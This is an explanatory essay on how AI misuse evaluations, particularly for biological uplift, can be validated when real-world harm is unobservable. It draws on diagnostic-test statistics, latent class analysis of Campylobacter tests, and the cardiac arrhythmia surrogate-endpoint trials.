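# Validating AI Safety Evaluations When the Harm They Predict Cannot Be Observed

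## What validation means when the outcome cannot be seen

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model that a developer or government institute uses to judge whether the model is safe to release or needs safeguards. Many evaluations concern misuse, such as helping someone break into computers, deceive people at scale or make a biological weapon. Validating an evaluation means checking its results against what it is meant to predict. Weather forecasters do this daily, but evaluators who conclude that a model could or could not help a novice make a biological weapon have no outcomes to check against, because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist's survey of the dispute, traces much of the disagreement among specialists to this gap.

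Doctors and courts face milder versions of the same problem. They often judge their tests against a surrogate, a measure that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe in time, or at all. Most of the vocabulary for doing this carefully comes from medical screening.

### The two-by-two table

Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers classify the same people twice, once with the screening test and once, independently, with a reference standard, which is the best available way to tell whether the condition is present. Reference standards used to be called "gold standards", but that term lost favour because they can be wrong too, as with laboratory tests for the gut bacterium *Campylobacter*. Together, the two results place each person in one of four cells. The counts below are for an example from *How to Ease the Pain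 of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, in which 1,000 people take a test and 50 of them have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | a = 45 | b = 190 | 235 |
| Test does not flag | c = 5 | d = 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, a/(a+c), here 45 of 50 or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, d/(b+d), here 760 of 950 or 80%. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of true cases among everyone tested, here 50 of 1,000 or 5%.

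Those measures are calculated down the columns, while predictive values are calculated along the rows. The positive predictive value, a/(a+b), is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here only 19%. The negative predictive value, d/(c+d), is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here a little over 99%. People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, a mistake Trevethan compares to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog.

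Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. In a heart surgery example from the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, if a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. A clinic that used the test in the table and told every flagged person "your chance of having this is 19%" would be calibrated. If the clinic moved to a population where half the people had the condition, 82% of its flags would be correct, so the 19% would be far too low, even though sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

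The effect of the base rate becomes extreme when the condition is very rare. Take a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, better than most screening tests in use, and apply it to ten million cases of which one in 100,000 is real. There are 100 real cases, and the test flags 99 of them. There are also 9,999,900 non-cases, and it flags 1% of those, which comes to 99,999. So 99 flags out of 100,098 are right, or about one in a thousand. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest, gives the general relation:

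PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR))

Here PPV is the positive predictive value, π is the base rate, and LR is the likelihood ratio, the rate at which the test flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags non-cases. In the example, LR is 99. For a flag to be right half the time, LR would have to be 99,999, which at the same sensitivity allows about one false flag per 101,000 non-cases. Converting the test's scores to better-calibrated probabilities does not help. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged.

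Clean results need the same care, because when the harm is rare enough, even a test that detects nothing has a high negative predictive value. Only one in 9.9 million of the cases that the test leaves unflagged is real, but a "test" that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

This arithmetic applies directly to systems that screen millions of users or conversations for a would-be attacker. Evaluations of models are harder to validate, because there are few models to test and nobody knows what share of them would enable an attack. Evaluators can tell which row of the table a model belongs in but cannot fill in the columns, so the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity, in the strict sense, are unknown.

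### Uplift is a comparison

The column headings also need defining, because "the model is dangerous" is too vague to check. The usual choice is misuse uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI model than with the other tools already available, such as a search engine. Uplift is what people achieve with the model minus what similar people achieve without it.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio is easier to compare across tasks scored in different units, but it hides the baseline. A rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million is fivefold, and so is a rise from 10% to 50%. Other organisations use the word "uplift" even more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that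 the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute applies it to help for bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

A score for the model alone lacks both halves of the definition, since it involves no user and no condition without the model. How much this matters is an empirical question, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, have some of the best evidence on it. They set biology novices problems from eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading language models, others with the internet only. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. (The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio.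 The plain ratio is nearer 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.)

The models' own scores would have been a poor guide to these gains. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253, about half as high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, assisted novices outscored the best model, 0.278 to 0.211, though a few participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, which may have raised the novices' scores. On a long virology design task, there was no uplift. Novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had little to add because both groups had been given the published paper describing the key method. They also report a faulty prompt and some model refusals on that task, so it is weak evidence about virology, but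 it does illustrate that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

It is hard to keep that group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that participants assigned to work without AI can open a commercial chatbot after hours, unlike placebo patients in a drug trial, who cannot get the drug. This tends to shrink the measured difference between the groups. Evaluators also need to define success in advance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition should follow from an explicit risk model. For a lone, low-skilled attacker, for example, the relevant gain might be finishing a procedure with poor reagents and no new equipment, which an ordinary accuracy score would miss.

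### Why the outcomes are missing

Suppose evaluators had agreed on all of this. They would still lack cases, for four reasons which call for different remedies.

Biological attacks are rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, as Transformer notes, but the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. No one can estimate how much a particular model changes the frequency of attacks from a handful of cases, and developers replace their models long before another attack is likely.

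Attackers also conceal what they do, and a deliberate outbreak can be hard to tell from a natural one. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox through blankets. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, and it is still unclear how many of those deaths the plot caused. An attack involving AI would also raise the question of whether it would have happened without AI. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI models, guesses that the first offenders will be people who could almost have managed without AI. If so, the model's contribution would be very hard to prove.

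If a developer responds to an alarming result by adding safeguards and no attack follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. In medicine, acting on a prediction can even cause the harm it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that using a model's predictions can harm a group of patients while the model continues to separate good outcomes from bad ones just as well. For example, doctors might withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, who then die as predicted. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, since using it changed nothing. One response, described in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, is to predict what would happen under a specified treatment. For an AI model,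 this would mean predicting what would happen if the company released it without safeguards, but a company that takes the warning seriously will add safeguards, so that outcome won't be observed.

The last reason is ethical. Researchers could in principle settle the matter by giving some people the model, withholding it from others, and asking everyone to make and release a pathogen, but nobody may run that experiment. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that resemble the dangerous one, and must then show that the resemblance is close enough.

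### Two kinds of validity

Criterion validity is evidence that a test predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predicting performance in real deployment as a special case of criterion validity. Construct validity is evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. For a written virology exam, evidence of criterion validity would be that high scorers later succeed more often in growing viruses. Evidence of construct validity would be that scores depend on practical virological knowledge rather than, say, a knack for eliminating wrong answers. Psychometricians often count criterion evidence as part of construct validity. Separating the two is useful here because researchers can collect much of the other evidence for construct validity without any attack taking place.

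According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that evidence should show that a benchmark's tasks cover the relevant domain and that its scores correlate with scores on related tests but not on unrelated ones. Repeatable scores are not enough, because a benchmark can omit the same part of an ability every time. So far, little evidence of validity is available. In the review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38% of the safety benchmarks surveyed tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% relied on single, isolated exchanges with a model.

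Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to get partway to criterion validity without live trials. Experts would rate tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and reversibility. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks before extending the claim to tasks they cannot run. The idea is sensible, but the details are still imprecise. In the main text, a proxy must explain a quarter of the variation in similar tasks, while the appendix allows a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. In the appendix's worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target has an 88% chance of being valid, but the same formula and parameters give a 68% chance to a proxy with no similarity to its target. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the parameters for illustration. Researchers would have to estimate them from real pairs of tasks, which can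 never include the most dangerous ones.

### The chain of stand-ins

For biological misuse, the stand-ins for harm form a chain: a model answers questions, a novice answers questions with the model's help, a novice completes laboratory tasks, an attacker succeeds, and people come to harm. Evaluators mostly measure the first step because it is cheap. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough laboratory study costs millions. It also concedes in its essay that the link between evaluation scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood".

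Each link can fail for its own reasons. Whether the model's answers improve the novice's depends largely on whether the novice knows how to use the model, as the molecular biology scores showed. Turning answers into laboratory work also takes manual skill, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that strong benchmark results did not clearly carry over into laboratory success.

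For later steps in the chain, there is no controlled evidence, only historical cases. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had made enough of the nerve agent sarin for a massacre on the Tokyo subway, but its members had not worked out how to disperse it. They punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and killed 14 people, while the aerosol they had planned to use might have killed hundreds or more. The gap between having a weapon and using it well exists for pathogens too, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this operational side is less well understood than production, which is what most evaluations test. A model that knows little virology might still be good at logistics, so a low score at the first step does not rule out a contribution at the fourth.

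Validating each step between a benchmark score and real-world harm does not validate the whole prediction. Suppose that benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with laboratory success, and laboratory success correlates at 0.7 with success in an attack. If benchmark scores are related to attack success only through laboratory success, and the relations are linear, the correlation between benchmark scores and attack success is 0.49. Without those assumptions, it could be anything from just under zero to 1. A well-known example of this problem comes from cardiology, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to increase deaths.

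SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track the results of a few expensive human studies and could then be used to estimate uplift cheaply for each new model. That could connect the first three steps, provided that the relation found in one generation of models holds in the next. The essay also says that evaluations can help rule out dangers when a model performs badly despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities, but that a mistaken all-clear would be far worse than a false alarm.

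## Campylobacter tests: measuring accuracy without a perfect reference

Gut infections with *Campylobacter* bacteria are far easier to verify than misuse uplift, because they are common, patients have no reason to hide them, and in principle each patient either has the infection or does not. But no available test can show for certain whether a patient is infected. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, tried to measure the accuracy of five tests on stool samples from 623 hospital patients in Bordeaux and Lyon, without treating any of the five as a perfect reference.

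The usual reference standard is culture, in which a laboratory spreads stool on a plate and waits for the bacteria to grow. *Campylobacter* is fragile and needs a low-oxygen atmosphere, so a sample left too long in ordinary air may grow nothing, and culture then misses the infection. False positives are rare because almost all of them come from contamination. Culture usually takes more than two days, whereas newer tests take 30 minutes to two hours. Of the other four tests in the study, one is PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, and three use antibodies to detect its antigens, molecules that the immune system recognises.

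If researchers treat culture as the truth, they record a false alarm whenever a new test finds an infection that culture missed, so the new test can look less accurate because it detects more infections.

### How a faulty reference distorts the results

Suppose a new test is perfect, and researchers check it against a reference with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They calculate the new test's sensitivity as the share of reference-positive people that it flags. For 10,000 people, the counts are:

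| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| True cases that the reference flags (80%) | 4,000 | 80 |
| Non-cases that the reference flags (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| All people that the reference flags | 4,250 | 575 |
| Of these, people that the perfect test flags | 4,000 | 80 |
| Apparent sensitivity of the perfect test | 94% | 14% |

A perfect test's apparent sensitivity equals the reference's positive predictive value. It falls sharply when true cases are rare, because many of the people the reference flags are healthy and the perfect test's correct negatives are counted as misses. When cases are common, the reference's misses lower the perfect test's apparent specificity. At a 50% base rate, the reference wrongly clears 1,000 infected people. The perfect test flags them all, and its apparent specificity drops to 83% because these results are counted as false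 positives.

Most of culture's errors are missed infections. If culture finds 82% of infections and never gives a false positive, a perfect test judged against culture will seem to be wrong in 18% of its positive results. Similarly, the French team estimated that using culture as the reference understated the other tests' positive predictive values by 12% to 18%.

Such errors can affect which tests doctors use. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial disease found in Thailand, that researchers had discarded because its specificity against culture was only 73%. When Lim and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients without assuming that culture was perfect, they estimated the test's specificity at 91% to 98%, depending on which other tests they included. They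 also estimated that culture found only about 62% of infections. These estimates depend on a statistical model's assumptions, but those are more plausible than the assumption behind the original 73%, that culture is perfect.

### Correcting for known errors

If the reference's error rates are known, algebra can remove the distortion. Let Se and Sp be the reference's sensitivity and specificity, N the number of people, e the number the reference flags, g the number the new test flags, and b the number that the new test flags but the reference does not. Then:

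Corrected sensitivity = (g × Sp − b) / (e − N × (1 − Sp))

The denominator subtracts the false positives that the reference would produce if everyone were healthy, leaving the number of true cases multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). The numerator is the number of true cases that the new test finds, multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels. In the example with a 1% base rate, the formula gives (95 − 20) / (575 − 500) = 75/75, or 100%, which is the correct result for the perfect test.

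But the denominator is so small that slightly different assumptions about the reference's specificity give very different results. If researchers assumed it was 96% instead of 95%, the same data would give a corrected sensitivity of 43%, and if they assumed 94.5%, it would be 298%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the formula on simulated data. They found that it recovered the true values well at moderate base rates but could produce impossible values when the base rate was below 10% or above 90%. At a base rate of 1%, the average estimated sensitivity was over five trillion, although sensitivity cannot exceed one.

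The choice of formula also affects the estimate. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsy. The cell test's uncorrected sensitivity was 65%. The formula above raised this to 89%, while another correction lowered it to 50%. In the simulations, the first formula did better when the two tests made their errors independently, but both corrections failed when the errors were correlated.

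Researchers also need the reference's error rates. These usually come from an earlier study that compared the reference with another standard, whose accuracy is then in question.

### Composite references and expert panels

Researchers who don't know the reference's error rates can combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, and the rule they choose determines which errors the combined reference makes. Suppose two tests each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. Counting a person as infected if either test is positive gives 96% sensitivity but only 90% specificity. Requiring both to be positive gives 64% sensitivity and 99.75% specificity. At a 1% base rate, a perfect new test would appear to have a sensitivity of 9% if judged by the either-positive rule and 72% if judged by the both-positive rule. When a condition is rare, a reference that misses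 36% of cases can therefore be much better than one that misses 4%.

The French reference laboratory in Bordeaux later used a composite of this kind. In *Evaluation of CAMPYLOBACTER QUIK CHEK™ rapid membrane enzyme immunoassay*, Franco, Bénejat and colleagues (2021) counted a stool sample as positive if culture was positive, or if culture was negative but both PCR and an antigen test were positive. Of 108 stored samples, 53 met this definition, including five that culture had missed. The new rapid test was positive for 51 of the 53 and negative for 52 of the other 55. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their composite is unknown. They defend it by citing the earlier results of Asselineau and colleagues, so its support rests partly on another imperfect reference.

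Two of the three apparent false alarms counted as errors only because of the composite's rule, which defined samples as negative if they were positive on the antigen test but negative on PCR. A different DNA test then found *Campylobacter* in both, so the rapid test may have been right. But the rapid test detects antigens, as does the antigen test in the composite, so both could have been wrong for the same reason.

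Researchers should keep the new test out of the composite, since otherwise they are partly comparing it with itself. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, also advises against retesting only the people on whom the new test and the reference disagree. A retest can turn an apparent error into a success, but nobody rechecks the cases in which both tests gave the same wrong result, so the new test's apparent accuracy can only rise.

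An expert panel replaces the fixed rule with judgement, using symptoms, scans and the later course of the illness to decide case by case who had the disease. Franco and colleagues did a little of this when they looked up the records of the five patients whose infections had been missed by culture. Four had a fever, two of those four had bloody diarrhoea, and none had another diagnosis, which makes it more believable that the infections were real. However, a panel that knows the new test's result may be swayed by it, and experts who trained similarly may share misconceptions. A panel also has an error rate, which is usually unknown.

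### Latent class analysis

The method that Asselineau and colleagues used does not give any test or panel the last word. Latent class analysis treats each person's true state as unobserved and supposes that everyone belongs to one of two hidden classes, infected or not. Each test has some probability of being positive in each class. The analyst then looks for the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce how often each pattern of results occurs. For two tests, with π for the base rate, the probability that both are positive is:

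π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

The first term covers infected people whom both tests catch, and the second covers uninfected people whom both wrongly flag.

Agreement between fallible tests can reveal how fallible they are because, in this model, only the true state makes tests agree more often than chance. The covariance of two tests, which is how much more often they flag the same person than they would by chance, is π(1 − π)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1). If a test is no better than a coin toss, its factor, Se + Sp − 1, is zero, and it agrees with the other tests no more often than chance. Three tests give three such covariances, and a test that agrees strongly with both of the others must have a large factor.

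Whether the data suffice depends partly on how many unknowns there are. Two tests in one population sort people into four cells (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The four proportions add up to one, so only three can vary independently. But there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate.

| Design | Unknowns | Free cells |
|---|---|---|
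| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Five tests, one population | 11 | 31 |

In 1980, Hui and Walter introduced the two-population design that is now named after them. A second population doubles the free cells to six but adds only one unknown, its base rate. The design requires the tests to be equally accurate in both populations and the base rates to differ. If the base rates were the same, the second population would repeat the proportions of the first, leaving only three useful numbers. Even when both conditions hold, there are two solutions, because swapping the labels "infected" and "uninfected" fits the data equally well. Lim and colleagues rule out the swapped solution by assuming that no test has a specificity below 40%.

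Hui and Walter illustrated their design with two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. In the reanalysis by Lim and colleagues, the estimated base rates were 2.8% and 71.6%, which are different enough for the design to work. The other two assumptions may not hold. Sanatorium patients may react to a test differently from people with milder infections. Both tests also put tuberculin into the skin and look for a reaction, so someone who has been exposed to a related bacterium could react to both. With six unknowns and six free cells, no data are left to check either assumption. A separate group of patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture provided some support for one result, Mantoux's estimated sensitivity of 96.6%.

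### When tests fail on the same cases

The most important assumption is conditional independence. Among infected people, whether one test misses a case must not affect the chance that another misses it, and the same must hold for false alarms among uninfected people. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why this assumption fails: tests may measure the same substance, or mild cases may be harder for every test to detect.

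Suppose, for example, that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are infected. Tests A and B work on the same principle, so both detect the same 80 infected people and miss the other 20. Test C detects all 100, and none of the three tests gives a false positive. Then 80 people test positive on all three tests, 20 test positive only on C, and 900 test negative on all three.

Latent class analysis that assumes conditional independence fits these numbers exactly but gives the wrong answer. It estimates a base rate of 8%, makes A and B perfect, and counts C's 20 extra detections as false alarms, which gives C a specificity of 97.8%. No other solution fits as well, except the mirror image that swaps the infected and uninfected labels. The true values fit badly because two tests with 80% sensitivity and independent errors would both catch only 64 of every 100 infected people. The agreement between the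 two flawed tests therefore makes the perfect one look inaccurate, and neither checking the model's fit nor testing more patients would reveal the mistake.

Human judges can also miss the same cases. Lim and colleagues reanalyse a study in which three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs in 1,692 asbestos workers. With the first radiologist as the reference, the second had a sensitivity of 52% and the third 60%. Latent class analysis estimated these sensitivities at 63% and 74%, and the first radiologist's at 75%. But if some thickening does not show on an X-ray, all three radiologists will miss it, and their true sensitivities will be lower than these figures. The same problem could affect AI models that grade other models' outputs.

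One can add terms to the model for correlated errors, but Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that this can leave more unknowns than the data can determine. The analyst must also decide which tests' errors to treat as correlated. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note in their review that models with different correlations can all fit well and yet give different accuracies, so the analyst can't rely on fit to choose between them. The analyst has to use knowledge of how the tests work to choose a model, or at least to narrow the options. It is better to start with tests that rely on different biological principles.

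### What the French team found

Asselineau and colleagues could not entirely avoid the problem, because three of their five tests detected antigens. They therefore compared three models. The first assumed conditional independence. The second gave each patient a random adjustment that raised or lowered the chance of a positive result on all five tests, and the third applied this adjustment only to the antigen tests.

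All five tests were negative in 522 of the 623 patients and positive in 41. These 563 patients provided little information about how the tests differed, which left 60 patients in whom at least two tests disagreed. Of the 32 possible patterns of results, only 17 occurred, and only ten occurred in three or more patients. The usual formulas for judging a model's fit are unreliable with counts this small, so the team simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how large a mismatch chance alone would produce.

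The independence model failed this check. It predicted that about 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did, as one would expect if some of the agreement came from shared errors. The model with a common adjustment for all five tests predicted 42, but it also failed overall. Only the model that linked the antigen tests passed, and its p-values were just above the 5% threshold. When the team checked the tests two at a time, they still found unexplained agreement in two of the ten pairs.

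Under this last model, 10.5% of the patients were infected, compared with the 9.0% that culture had found. Culture's sensitivity was 82% (95% confidence interval 70% to 90%), which means it missed roughly 12 of about 65 infections. The two best antigen tests had sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2%, and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%.

To check how much the estimates depended on the choice of model, the team removed each antigen test in turn. The estimates hardly changed, although the confidence intervals widened. This is somewhat reassuring, but two antigen tests always remained, so any errors those two shared remained too. Keeping only one antigen test alongside culture and PCR would be a stricter check. However, it would leave seven unknowns to estimate from seven free cells, so the team could not test the model's fit. The team also found no significant difference between the two hospitals,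 but with so few infections it could have detected only a large one.

The researchers also tried other ways of linking the tests, which performed worse, but they do not report them. They mention advice that analysts need at least ten tests to tell such structures apart. The main reason to believe the chosen model comes from biology, since tests that detect the same kind of molecule probably make some of the same mistakes. I would trust the finding that culture misses a meaningful share of infections more than the second digit of any sensitivity estimate.

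### What the hidden class represents

Even a well-fitting model shows only that the patients fall into two groups. The analyst then interprets one group as the patients who have the disease. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) stress in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* that the groups have a definite meaning only if all the tests respond to the same underlying condition.

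The group that the model infers from the *Campylobacter* tests is close to the group of patients made ill by the bacterium, but the two may differ. Culture detects living bacteria, while PCR and the antigen tests can also detect the remains of dead ones, so the model's group may include people whose infection is over. It may also include people who carry the bacterium but are ill for another reason. The model may also miss patients infected with rare species, because the PCR method and one of the antigen tests target the two most common species, *C. jejuni* and *C. coli*. A patient with *C. fetus*, which is often more serious, might test positive only by culture. The model would then probably count that patient as uninfected and culture's correct result as an error.

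A more troubling case is cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, for which doctors have long used biopsy as the reference. *Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy* combined biopsy with three non-invasive tests in patients with hepatitis C. It estimated that biopsy detected only 30% of cirrhosis, while two of the non-invasive tests detected over 90%. Biopsy may really be that poor, since a needle samples a tiny part of the liver. Alternatively, because the non-invasive tests outnumbered biopsy, the model may have fitted their shared results and identified a condition broader than cirrhosis. The best-fitting model assumed conditional independence, and its good fit is compatible with both explanations.

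The risk is greater for a vaguer condition such as "able to help a novice make a weapon". If an analyst applied the method to AI models' results on several written biology tests, it might divide the models neatly into two classes, but the classes might differ only in their skill at written tests. The scores alone could not show whether the higher-scoring class was dangerous.

To find out what a class represents, researchers need some cases whose true state they know independently. *Detecting Leishmania in dogs*, a study of tests for a parasite, lists ways to create them, such as adding the parasite to clean samples or deliberately infecting animals. Each method relies on an assumption, such as that the infection took hold. A laboratory could add *Campylobacter* to clean stool and know which samples were positive, but would still have to show that the tests perform as well on samples from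 patients.

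## Heart-rhythm drugs: when a surrogate misleads

With *Campylobacter*, the difficulty was finding out who had the infection. Cardiologists in the 1980s could count a patient's irregular heartbeats with a portable recorder, and deaths were not in dispute, but they were wrong about how irregular heartbeats and death were connected.

People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Several studies had shown that, among patients whose hearts pumped equally well, those with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*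 (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the first large test of whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to randomise 4,400 patients, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. All the patients had previously had a heart attack. They had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them.

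Before randomising anyone, the doctors openly tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it suppressed the patient's extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only those patients entered the main trial, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who a placebo. The trial therefore compared survival only among patients who had already shown the hoped-for response on the surrogate.

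After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk of death at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo:

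| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and the need for a pacemaker were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, so tracking these milder events would not have revealed the danger.

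Moricizine had shown no significant harm by then, so the investigators continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II. They enrolled patients at higher risk and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, now compared the drug with placebo from the first dose. More patients died on moricizine than on placebo in the first two weeks, and the investigators stopped this trial early too. The original trial could not have revealed an early excess like this because everyone in it took a drug during the initial phase. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an irregular rhythm, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gave no sign of a benefit.

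Researchers still disagree about how far the result extends. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, accepts the warning for heart-attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly applied it to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### Why a good predictor can fail

Extra beats might predict death because both result from the same damage to the heart muscle. If so, a drug that removed the beats would leave the damage and the risk unchanged. Adjusting for how well the heart pumps only partly addresses this concern, because that measurement doesn't capture all differences in damage.

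In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Most of that gap remained after adjustment for other differences between them. Easy suppression was a sign that a patient was at lower risk, but without a placebo group, a doctor who saw these patients do well would have credited the drugs.

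A treatment can also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. Maloney describes how a rhythm drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rapid rhythm, or make the heart more likely to lose its rhythm altogether when its blood supply falls. The investigators could not say which mechanism caused the deaths in CAST. A treatment can also help in ways the surrogate misses. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after heart attacks, apparently not through their effect on extra beats, so judging them by that effect alone would have underestimated their benefit.

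The worst case has a name, the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 50 (10%) | 16 (16%) |
| Patients with few extra beats | 500 | 900 |
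| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 72 (8%) |
| All deaths | 60 | 88 |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often, and the drug cuts the number with frequent beats from 500 to 100. Applying the placebo group's death rates to the drug group would predict 28 deaths. The actual number is 88, because the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by six percentage points, independently of its effect on extra beats.

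Even without a separate toxic effect, a drug can improve the surrogate on average and still increase deaths if it causes extra beats in the patients who are vulnerable to them. Suppose extra beats are harmless in 900 of 1,000 patients, but among the other 100 they kill half of those who have them. Without the drug, 400 of the first group and 40 of the second have extra beats, and 20 people die. The drug stops the beats in 300 patients in the first group but starts them in 20 more in the second. The number of patients with extra beats falls from 440 to 160, while deaths rise from 20 to 30.

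### Prentice's criteria

While CAST was under way, the biostatistician Ross Prentice was working out what a surrogate would have to do to deserve the name. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, rejected the common practice of accepting any measure that correlated well with the outcome. On his definition, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions:

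λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ(t) is the rate at which the outcome, say death, occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it. S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The first condition requires that once we know a patient's surrogate history, we learn nothing more about the risk of death from knowing the treatment. The second requires that the surrogate carry some information about that risk. Prentice also requires that the treatment's effects on the surrogate not cancel out, as they would if a drug raised some patients' risk and lowered others' by the same total amount.

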